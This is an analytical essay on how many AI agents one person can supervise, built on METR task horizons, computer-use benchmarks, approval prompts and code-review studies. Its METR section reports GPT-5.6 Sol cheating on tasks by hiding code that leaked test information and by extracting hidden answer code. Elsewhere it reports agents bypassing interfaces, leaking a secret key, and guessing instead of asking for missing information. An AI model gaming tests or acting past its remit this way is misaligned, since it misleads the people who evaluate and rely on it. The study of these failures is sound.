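The difficulty had been growing for some months. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

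OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June 2026, because it cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had tested in the same software setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with these runs:

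| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the runs leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data, so it is not a neutral compromise.

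The first row is the relevant one for someone supervising agents, because a developer who asks for a working feature has not received it if the agent has only found a way to satisfy the tests. This value still depends on METR's reviewers finding the cheating, and every cheating attempt they miss counts as a success. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the same model may cheat more or less often in an operator's own projects.

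METR has since moved towards harder tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. The values for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol come from the older set of tasks.

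### From human time to clock time

A task that takes a person two hours rarely takes an agent two hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they take fewer actions, often write a piece of code in one go, and look fewer things up. METR gives no exact factor because it varies with the company that runs the model and the software around it. The horizon is calculated only from human times and success rates, so this factor is not needed to compute it.

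Neglect time depends on how fast the agent works. Suppose an operator is satisfied with an agent's results on tasks that take a human 100 minutes, and the agent works five times as fast as a human. It then runs for 20 minutes, as in the invented example, and with 5-minute stops the fan-out is 5. If a new version has the same horizon but works ten times as fast as a human, its neglect time falls to 10 minutes and its fan-out to 3. Fan-out fell with faster robots in Olsen and Wood's mazes for the same reason.

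An operator also cannot measure the factor once and apply it to every task. A test suite takes 15 minutes to run whether a person or an agent starts it, so tasks with a lot of testing speed up less than tasks that consist mostly of writing. METR's remark about speed also covers only successful runs. An agent that fails may give up early or keep going until someone stops it, and an operator cannot tell which from the speed of its successful runs.

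### From a 50% success rate to the rate an operator needs

An operator running five hypothetical agents, with a stop every five minutes, handles 96 runs in an eight-hour day. If half of them fail, the operator has 48 failures to find and fix. An 80% success rate leaves about 19 failures, 95% about five, and 99% about one. How many an operator can tolerate depends on how hard the failures are to find and how much damage they do, but few people would call a 50% success rate acceptable performance for unattended work.

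METR reports horizons only for success rates of 50% and 80%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliability at all, and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. A few broken tasks would also ruin the result, because even a perfect agent cannot reach 99% if a scoring error makes one task in fifty impossible.

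Anyone can extend the logistic curve to higher success rates. Taking the two values for Mythos Preview at face value, the odds of success fall from 4:1 (80%) to 1:1 (50%) as task length grows by a factor of 5.16, from 186 minutes to 960. The odds are then proportional to *t* raised to the power −ln 4/ln 5.16, or about −0.84. The curve reaches a 95% success rate (odds of 19:1) at about 29 minutes and 99% (odds of 99:1) at about 4 minutes. The table converts these lengths into fan-out, assuming a hypothetical agent five times as fast as a human and the usual hypothetical 5-minute stop.

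| Required success rate | Task length in human time | Agent's running time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 192 minutes | 39 |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | 37 minutes | 8.4 |
| 95% | 29 minutes | 6 minutes | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 50 seconds | 1.2 |

With the same model, one operator can supervise 39 agents or barely more than one, depending on the success rate the operator requires. Anyone who quotes a fan-out derived from a task horizon therefore has to state that success rate.

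The two lower rows are extrapolations, and small changes in the inputs move them a long way. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), gives 4 hours as the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview. With that value, the 95% horizon rises to 51 minutes and the 99% horizon to 10. The 16 hours is also only a lower bound. If the 50% horizon were really 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed where it is, the curve would be flatter, and the 95% horizon would fall to 13 minutes. A better result at 50% would then imply a worse one at 95%. (In practice, new data would probably shift both values.)

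The formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship instead, and found that it was close to linear except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Their model predicted held-out results better than the straight line did. The estimates of 4 and 29 minutes both lie within the flat range. If a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 5-minute one, the operator cannot use human time to tell where 95% reliability turns into 99%.

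### Half-lives and declining hazards

A simpler rule for converting between success rates was popular for a while. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, now also the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. One way to get such a curve is a task made of many steps, where failing at any one step fails the whole and the agent seldom recovers from its mistakes.

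The half-life model fixes the ratio between any two horizons. The 80% horizon must be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. METR measured 80% and 50% horizons of 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For Mythos Preview the ratio is 3.1/16, or 0.19, and lower if the true 50% horizon is above 16 hours. A half-life of 16 hours would put the 80% horizon at 5 hours 9 minutes, two hours above the measured value. It would put the 95% and 99% horizons at 71 and 14 minutes, between two and four times as long as the logistic curve does. Someone who applied the half-life rule to the 50% horizon would therefore leave agents unattended for too long.

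Ord has withdrawn the hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton that replaced the exponential with a Weibull curve. If the curve's extra parameter, *k*, is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, the rate falls over the course of a task. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, which implies an 80% horizon 0.15 times the 50% horizon. The ratio for Mythos Preview lies between this and Ord's original 0.32. Agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon, and worse on the shorter tasks that an operator would want to delegate.

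The evidence doesn't settle which curve to use for those shorter tasks. Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull gave a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long. A Weibull curve drawn through the two Mythos values gives 22 minutes at 95% and 2 minutes at 99%. The curves disagree less here because both have to pass through the same points. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and this applies to the 4 minutes in the table too.

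### Finishing a task and making progress

Even a well-measured horizon gives only the chance that an agent finishes a task without help. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which in turn depends on when the agent's performance becomes unacceptable, and a score of success or failure does not record that moment. An agent that misread the first line of its instructions gets the same zero as one that did everything right until the final step, even though the operator could correct the second agent with one sentence.

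The half-life model is too simple, but it shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes it 20 minutes, and that when it makes a fatal mistake it continues to the end without noticing. The average time before the mistake, counting successful runs as 20 minutes, is

$$\int_0^{20} 2^{-t/20}\,dt = \frac{20 \times 0.5}{\ln 2} \approx 14.4 \text{ minutes}$$

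The agent finishes half of its tasks but makes progress for 72% of the time, or 14.4 minutes of each 20-minute run. With 5-minute stops and no overlap, an average of four out of five agents will appear to be working, and about 2.9 (14.4/5) will be making progress. The operator should count progress from failed runs only if some of it can be saved. If none can, only half of the runs contribute anything, and the equivalent of two agents is doing useful work.

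Declining failure rates don't show when an operator should check on an agent, because the curves come from comparing short tasks with long ones, and nobody observed when the mistakes happened within a run. If most fatal mistakes come early, a check in the first few minutes would catch them, and the agent could then run unattended for a long time. But Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, produces the same overall decline. GPT-5's results, with a third of the tasks always succeeding and a third always failing, look like such a mixture. An early check would still be useful in that case, since the hard tasks tend to go wrong first, but recognising a hard task before delegating it would be better.

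Agents at work can also ask their operators for help, which the agents in METR's tests cannot do. Suppose an agent lacks one piece of information it needs for a two-hour task. It would fail the task on the benchmark, but at work it could stop after ten minutes, get the answer, and finish. In this case the horizon underestimates what the agent and operator can achieve together, but overestimates how long the operator can be away, because the agent needs an answer after ten minutes.

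### From benchmark tasks to real work

METR measures tasks by how long they would take someone new to the project. It compares its two-hour task with what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and says that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. A developer who knows the code may need much less time for the same job. Naam puts the estimated gap at up to a factor of ten. Operators who judge a task by how long it would take them should therefore expect the agent's horizon to be shorter than METR's figure.

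The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about AI replacing knowledge workers, and quotes differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few are unforgiving of mistakes. The last difference matters particularly for unattended work, because an agent that damages a practice environment can repair it and still pass, but later success doesn't undo the harm of deleting a customer's data. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative sample of people. This would affect the hours assigned to the models more than their ranking.

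METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Later studies have further examined whether code that passes tests is acceptable. The November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one of these, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, where METR says it found similar growth in horizons but different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

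The most direct comparison with real work uses data from the AI companies. OpenAI published success rates for its researchers' tasks in September 2026, and Naam interpreted them as showing little growth in the length of task that agents could handle. OpenAI released a longer series with a revised method in November, and Google DeepMind has published a similar chart for a single period. Naam now estimates that the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure above what the company reports to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

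These multiples imply benchmark horizons of roughly nine and six hours, which METR did not measure. Naam derived these horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The gaps shrink to about 12 and 21 times when measured against the 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, although that compares models from different companies and months. Part of the remaining gap is the difference between the time a newcomer needs and the time an expert needs. If that difference accounts for the full factor of ten, little of the gap remains at OpenAI, and a factor of two remains at Google.

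The OpenAI figures also need correcting in the other direction, because people stepped in on many of the longer successful tasks. If they also helped with shorter ones, the longest tasks that agents can complete alone 80% of the time are shorter than 16 minutes.

For an operator, it matters little how much of the gap comes from whose time is measured and how much from the messiness of real work. The 16 minutes is in the time of people who know the project, which is the unit a developer would use to size a task. At the hypothetical fivefold speed, 16 minutes of work becomes a run of about 3.2 minutes, which is of the same order of magnitude as the turns observed in Claude Code. With 5-minute stops, fan-out is 3.2/5 + 1, or about 1.6.

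### Horizons as a ceiling and as a trend

The best case for using horizons is that all three conversions lower the estimate of neglect time. Agents are faster than people, operators need more than a 50% success rate, and real work is messier than the tests. Neglect time should therefore be well below the 50% horizon, which makes the horizon a safe upper bound. Horizons also reflect an ability that unattended agents need, which is carrying out long sequences of actions. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a task takes a human strongly predicts whether a model succeeds, and that agents seem to have more trouble stringing together such sequences than with the individual steps.

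In ordinary cases, an agent can run unattended for longer than its task horizon. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An operator can leave an agent with that list for a week, and it may solve most of the problems even if its horizon is only a few hours. Waiting for builds and tests also lengthens a run without making the task harder. Some operators can also accept a low success rate. For example, if an agent is trying to make a function faster and a reliable test rejects every version that is slower or wrong, a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

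A task horizon can limit the size of a single connected piece of work at a given success rate. For the strongest models it doesn't provide even that limit, because "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound and GPT-5.6 Sol's interval under the usual rule runs up to 40 hours. The ceiling of 39 agents in the table above is too high to have kept anyone from starting too many.

Task horizons are more promising for predicting trends in neglect time, because the size of the conversion factors doesn't matter as long as they stay constant. If the horizon doubled, neglect time would double too. The invented agent's neglect time would rise from 20 minutes to 40, raising fan-out from 5 to 9. Some evidence supports constant factors. In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. Hamilton found that *k* changed little as models improved, which suggests that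 horizons at higher success rates also grew at about the same rate, although nobody has measured them.

The other factors are less stable. If the next model has twice the horizon and works twice as fast, its neglect time does not change. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that a tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam finds that the 80% task length for real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

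An operator who hears that a new model's task horizon has doubled has a reason to try it on larger tasks. The operator should add agents only if those tasks succeed and the agents run longer between stops.

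## Agents that operate a computer screen

Most of the runs and horizons discussed so far are from coding agents. A computer-use agent works through the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a person. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) describes the usual loop. The software takes a screenshot and sends it to a language model with the task history. The model generates the next action, such as "click the Open button", and in some systems a second, smaller model converts this into screen coordinates. The software then performs the click or keystroke and takes another screenshot.

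The agent sees nothing between screenshots. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) measured two to three seconds from an action to the next screenshot in standard software, most of it a fixed pause that lets the application respond. Cutting this delay to under 0.03 seconds increased the average task time of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 90 to 99 seconds, because some screenshots arrived before a dialog had opened. Agents also act on screens that have changed since the last screenshot. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a task in which an agent correctly locates the close button of a moving pop-up, then clicks where the button used to be.

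A developer can undo a coding agent's bad edit from the version history, and a test suite catches some of the errors. A sent message or a submitted payment has no comparable safeguards. The results of screen tasks are also harder to check. Yuan and colleagues could score their tasks because annotators had written an average of 27 checks for each one, but an operator who delegates an expense claim has no such checks. A single click can therefore take an agent's performance from good to unacceptable, and neglect time ends at the first action that the operator would not let the agent take unsupervised.

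### An agent that someone has to watch

An operator who does not trust an agent with such actions can watch it work. Constant watching counts as interaction time and leaves no neglect time, so in Olsen and Wood's version of the formula, fan-out equals the overlap *O* (the share of interaction time during which the agent is also active), which is never more than 1. A better model may finish sooner and make fewer mistakes, but an operator who has to watch it constantly can still run only one agent.

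### Stops that the product requires

Products can also use rules to end a run. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that sorts actions by whether the user could reverse them. It always requires the user's approval for irreversible actions, such as uploading a file, and never for reversible ones, such as scrolling. When an action might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether that particular action needs approval. The user also approves the agent's plan before work starts and any visit to a website outside a permitted list. The agent can hand the browser over to the user when it needs payment details or meets a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out.

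A better model does not lengthen runs that end at a required stop, such as a payment page, because the agent stops there whether or not it would have paid the right amount. When the agent hands over control for a login, it does nothing while the operator types, so overlap is zero. If a product requires the user to watch the agent on certain sites, such as a bank's, overlap is close to 1 and fan-out is at most 1 until the agent leaves the site.

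Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people run three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes into a file and comparing aquarium prices. Half thought it was unnecessary to approve an item for the shopping cart, but several wanted to approve payments. One said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose."

Approval also protects the operator only if the operator reads the request. In an initial survey of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of permission requests from agents that use software tools, only three said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. If people treat a screen agent's confirmations the same way, logged interaction times will be very short and fan-out will be high, even though nobody is checking the purchases.

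### A form with two confirmations

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person takes 5 minutes to fill in a form and an agent takes 15. The operator spends 1 minute on the instruction, half a minute on each of two confirmations, and 1 minute checking the result. That totals 3 minutes per form, so the common formula gives 15/3 + 1 = 6 agents.

| How the form gets done | Operator's time per form | Fan-out | Forms per hour |
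|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 5 minutes | none | 12 |
| Agent with two confirmations | 3 minutes | 6 | 20 |
| The same, with the operator watching for 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 3.6 | 12 |
| The same, with the operator watching throughout | 18 minutes | 1 | 3.3 |

A person supervising six agents completes only two-thirds more forms than one working by hand, because each form still takes 3 minutes of the person's time instead of 5. Watching the agent for another two minutes per form, perhaps on the payment page, would remove the gain, although fan-out would still be 3.6.

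If the agent were three times as fast, an operator who doesn't watch it would have a lower fan-out and complete no more work, as in the earlier example of a faster agent. An operator who watches throughout would spend 8 minutes on each form, which is still slower than doing it by hand.

The timing of the confirmations also matters. If they come after 5 and 10 minutes, the operator can never leave the agent for more than 5 minutes, but if both come on the last page, the operator can be away for nearly 15 minutes and deal with them together. Two participants in the Magentic-UI study asked for several questions in one interruption rather than questions spread over time.

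### How long screen agents run

In 2025, agents were much slower than people. Abhyankar and colleagues timed two leading open-source agents on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop jobs. An agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which should take someone with basic computer experience less than 30 seconds. The agents spent most of their time on calls to large models for planning and for checking the previous step. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because each call included the whole history.

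They also report that the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. This range is the top agent's success rate (41.4%) divided by two versions of an efficiency score (15.6% and 9.6%), not a direct count of steps, and the score also penalises steps wasted on failed tasks. *UI-CUBE* (2025) compared step counts directly and found that agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones.

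The speed gap has since closed on short tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra averaged 90 seconds on 50 OSWorld tasks and scored 90.8%. The published human figures are 112 seconds and 72.4%, though they come from the original set of 369 tasks. On three benchmarks with longer tasks, Astra's runs averaged about 8 to 25 minutes, depending on the benchmark and on how much reasoning the model did. Nobody supervised these runs, so the time between human inputs would be shorter in a product that requires confirmations.

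At these speeds, watching an agent can be worthwhile on long tasks even with a fan-out of 1. If an agent takes 90 seconds on a task that would take a person 112 seconds, the operator saves at most 22 seconds, and writing the instruction probably takes at least that long. The tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and Astra averaged about 15 minutes on 52 of them. An operator who watched all 15 minutes would still save more than an hour on a typical task if the agent finished it correctly.

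Long runs can also be a sign of a poor agent. On the same 52 tasks, Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged 80 minutes at its highest reasoning setting and scored 28.5%, while Astra averaged 15 minutes and scored 75.0%. If each stop is again assumed to take 5 minutes, the formula gives 17 agents per person for Kimi K3 and 4 for Astra. In the Magentic-UI tests on live websites, the median failed run lasted 237 seconds and the median successful run lasted 114 seconds.

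Abhyankar and colleagues describe one such run, in which an agent had to make Bing the default search engine. It planned the correct click but kept clicking near the browser's tabs instead of in the settings for 18 steps and 27 minutes. An operator glancing at the screen would have seen the problem.

### Partial scores and finished tasks

Yuan and colleagues built 108 long tasks across office programs, specialist software and simulated websites. In one, an expense claim, the agent must read the policy, match receipts to bank charges, find an employee's details in an old report and respond to an email that arrives halfway through. The agent earns partial credit for each check it passes, but a task counts as complete only if everything is right.

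The best agent in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 54.8% partial credit but completed 20.6% of the tasks. None of the models that the paper plots by task length completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. An operator running five agents with a 20.6% completion rate could expect about one finished task per round and four that need more work. The partial work saves time only if finding and fixing the problems takes less time than starting again.

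Later models score higher. Astra's best result in Aggarwal and colleagues' tests was a partial score of 76.9%. That score is from a selection of 52 tasks, so its difference from 54.8% is not a reliable measure of progress. The score also doesn't show how many tasks Astra finished, since partial credit and completion differed widely in the June results.

Astra's results were consistent on short tasks. In five attempts at each of the 50 OSWorld tasks, it got full credit every time on 42 tasks and never on six. An operator could therefore supervise the agent for a few attempts at a routine job and then leave it to work alone. However, each benchmark attempt started from a fresh copy of the task, and real websites change.

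Failures on long tasks can also do damage. Yuan and colleagues describe an agent that published a project with a secret access key in one of its files. Another filled the disk by downloading 372 megabytes of audio when only 398 megabytes were free. In about a third of the 216 runs they examined from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the visible interface, for example by reading a web page's internal data. Watching the screen therefore provides less protection.

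### When an agent should ask for help

Agents in OSWorld 2.0 often guessed when they should have asked the benchmark's simulated user for missing information. In a visa-related task, for example, the weaker agents submitted incomplete applications without requesting the financial evidence they lacked. An agent that guesses stops less often, so the formula gives it a higher fan-out even though its work is worse. Only six of the 108 tasks test this behaviour, which is too few to rank models on it.

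Mozannar and colleagues measured how much agents benefit from a user's help, using 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and file handling. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and another language model played the user. This simulated user either had a human-written plan for each question or had no extra information but ran on a stronger model, o4-mini.

| Setting | Correct answers | Tasks with a help request | Requests per such task |
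|---|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | none | none |
| User with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| User with a written plan | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

Accuracy rose by 21.6 percentage points with a simulated user who had the plan, while the agent asked for help only about once in every nine tasks. The help requests can't account for the whole gain, because they would add only 10 points even if every one turned a failure into a success. The simulated user also commented on the agent's plan at the start, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent had none. An operator who wanted the same benefit would have to review every plan, which would add interaction time to every task.

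The agent makes few requests partly because the prototype's instructions are to ask only after its other options have failed. Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording of those instructions through informal use because they had no data on the right moment to interrupt.

Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, look for that moment in the model's internal states. Their system starts each task with a small, cheap model and hands over to Claude Opus 5 when the small one seems likely to fail. It first records the small model's internal states on practice tasks and labels them by outcome. During a new task it computes

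$$u(h) = d^2_{\text{pass}}(h) - d^2_{\text{fail}}(h)$$

where *h* is the current state and the two distances run to the average state in past successes and past failures. A high *u* means that the state looks more like the failures, and above a threshold the larger model takes over.

With one small model, the system handed 64% of OSWorld tasks to the large model and had a success rate of 73.7%, compared with 61.7% when it chose the same share of tasks at random. About half of this advantage came from having the small model monitor the large one after the handover. Without this monitoring, the success rate was 67.9%.

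These handovers are a poor guide to how often a person would have to step in, because Wang and colleagues set the threshold to hit a target rate, and because the larger model keeps the task until the end, whereas an operator might answer one question and leave. The signal is also weak once a task is under way. On the two models they report, a failing step scored higher than a successful one 58% and 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An operator who relied on it would get many needless interruptions and still miss many failures.

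A simpler approach is to make the agent reconsider just before an irreversible action. *SEAM* (2026) reports an experiment in which software replayed booking tasks up to the review page, where the next click commits the booking, and asked the agent to answer "submit" or "stop". This reduced harmful bookings by 5 to 12 percentage points and legitimate ones by less than 3 points. The effect depended on where the warning sign was. When it appeared on the review page, harmful bookings fell by 17 to 27 points. The question had almost no effect when the agent had read the warning sign several steps earlier, in the email requesting the booking.

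A human operator who sees only the review page would lack the same fact. A confirmation request showing the original email beside the booking would give the operator a better chance of catching the mistake, but would take longer to read.

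## How long people take to answer and review an agent

The hypothetical operator spends 5 minutes on every stop, but real stops range from a one-second click to hours of reading. The time depends on the kind of stop, and it includes noticing the stop, reading the agent's question or output, judging it and replying.

A permission request, such as whether the agent may run a command, takes little reading and a single click to answer. Judging it can be hard, because the operator has to predict what the command will do. A design question, such as whether deleted accounts should be recoverable, is also quick to read and answer, but the operator may never have thought about it and may need to ask a colleague. When an agent reports finished work, the operator spends most of the stop reading and judging it. Review time is the part of interaction time spent checking the agent's work.

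Reviews often take several passes. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw their workflows. One developer checked how many tests passed and then tried out the feature by hand. When the developers found a problem, they sent the agent a correction or fixed the code themselves, then reviewed the result again. Some also recorded the lesson in a file that agents read at the start of later tasks.

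Olsen and Wood's four-part account of interaction time does not cover two of these activities. A manual fix takes the operator's time without producing an instruction, and updating a shared file lengthens the current interaction to shorten later ones. Giving the agent its next task can also take a while, because developers often revised a plan several times before handing it over.

### Why one average misleads

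Suppose an operator handles 20 stops, with these invented times:

| Kind of stop | Number | Time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission click | 15 | 20 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Design question | 3 | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Review of finished work | 2 | 40 minutes | 80 minutes |

The mean is 100/20 = 5 minutes, so with 20-minute runs the fan-out is still 5. But only three of the 20 stops take 5 minutes, and during a 40-minute review the other four agents finish their runs and sit idle. The mean gives the operator's total workload correctly, but the operator cannot keep all five agents working continuously.

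The fan-out formula uses the mean length of a stop, just as it uses the mean run length, and most of that mean comes from the two reviews. Using the median stop of 20 seconds (1/3 of a minute) instead would give a fan-out of 20/(1/3) + 1 = 61. Halving the time for reviews would save the operator 40 minutes, compared with two and a half minutes from halving the time for every permission click.

If the operator turns off permission requests, the five remaining stops take 19 minutes on average, nearly four times as long as before. The agents' 400 minutes of work now fall into five runs of 80 minutes, so the fan-out is 80/19 + 1, or about 5.2. This is barely different from before because the operator has saved only 5 minutes in total. Combining the new run length with the old interaction time would wrongly give 80/5 + 1 = 17, because the two averages come from different sets of stops.

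### What pull-request records measure

Most data on reviewing agents' work comes from pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a team can review before merging them into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had called in June 2025 for using AI to double productivity. By April 2026, each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests per month as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer had about doubled.

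The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, but each reviewer wrote comments on only slightly more pull requests than before. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout, about half received a human approval without any comment. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so there were about 1.7 times as many commented reviews (3.1 × 21/39), shared among 1.5 times as many reviewers. Nearly all of the extra load was handled through silent approvals and automated reviews.

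After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments, but no more rounds of revision. He et al. interpret this as a sign that reviewers engaged more closely, though the AI-authored changes may also have been more complex in ways that the size adjustment missed.

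The 20% refers to elapsed time, which includes nights, meetings and other work. In 2026, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive human review took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge, which is longer than anyone spent reading them. If reviewers are busier, elapsed time can rise while the time they spend on each change falls.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones and drew more comments, but the differences were negligible. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that they spent less time in review and drew fewer comments, even per changed line. A change can merge quickly because nobody looked at it. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without an explicit review, and they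 closed faster than the others.

These records also mostly measure the time of someone other than the developer running the agents. He et al. measure from the first review by someone other than the author, but a developer who runs several agents is usually the author of the agents' pull requests and checks the work before opening them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* points out that if the agent counts as a tool, that developer is reviewing their own work and independent review has sharply declined.

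Independent review is rarest for people who run many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by another person, but the share fell below 30% for operators of agent fleets. These operators' earlier habits explain part of the gap, because only about half of their pull requests had such a review in early 2024, before agents were in use. For pull requests without one, the operator may be the only person who checks the code, and the records do not show how long that check took.

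### Timing people while they review

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) timed people directly with an eye tracker. They gave 32 software practitioners four Python files of about 77 lines each and up to 10 minutes to review each file. Two of the files had passages labelled as AI-generated, although people had written all the code. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given passage with a label and others saw it without one.

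Participants spent longer looking at labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. Khojah and colleagues used the length of participants' eye movements as a measure of thoroughness, and it did not change.

The experiment set a limit of ten minutes for 77 lines, so it doesn't show how long a proper review takes. The task was also simpler than most real reviews, since each file was self-contained and there were no tests to run. An operator checking an agent's work often has to find out what else in the project depends on the change.

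It is hard to adjust review times for the size of a change because every review includes a fixed amount of time for tasks such as opening the change and finding out what it is for. *DeputyDev* (2025), which evaluates an AI review assistant, reports that average review time fell by 28.82% per pull request and by 42.19% per line. It explains the difference with a made-up example in which a 10-line change goes from 10 minutes to 5 and a 100-line change from 50 minutes to 45. The average time per change falls by 16.7%, but the average of the two per-line times falls by 36.7% because it gives both changes equal weight. Total minutes divided by total lines also falls by 16.7%.

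A figure for review minutes per line, measured on changes of one size, is hard to apply to changes of another size. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) divides the days from opening a pull request to the final decision by thousands of lines changed. On that measure, a 10-line change appears a hundred times slower to review than a 1,000-line change if both wait a day.

None of these studies measured both hands-on review time across several change sizes and the share of faults reviewers found. Without both, a review time for a 500-line change cannot be used in the fan-out formula.

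### Review time depends on how much the operator wants to find

An operator can end a review at any moment by approving the work. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, the label changed how long people looked at the same code. A short review may therefore mean that the interface makes problems easy to see, or that the operator hardly looked.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 59% said understanding and reviewing code they had not written was very or extremely mentally demanding, and 55% said large changes or changes across many files were difficult to review. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who do this may approve harder changes sooner, so measured review time could fall as difficulty rises.

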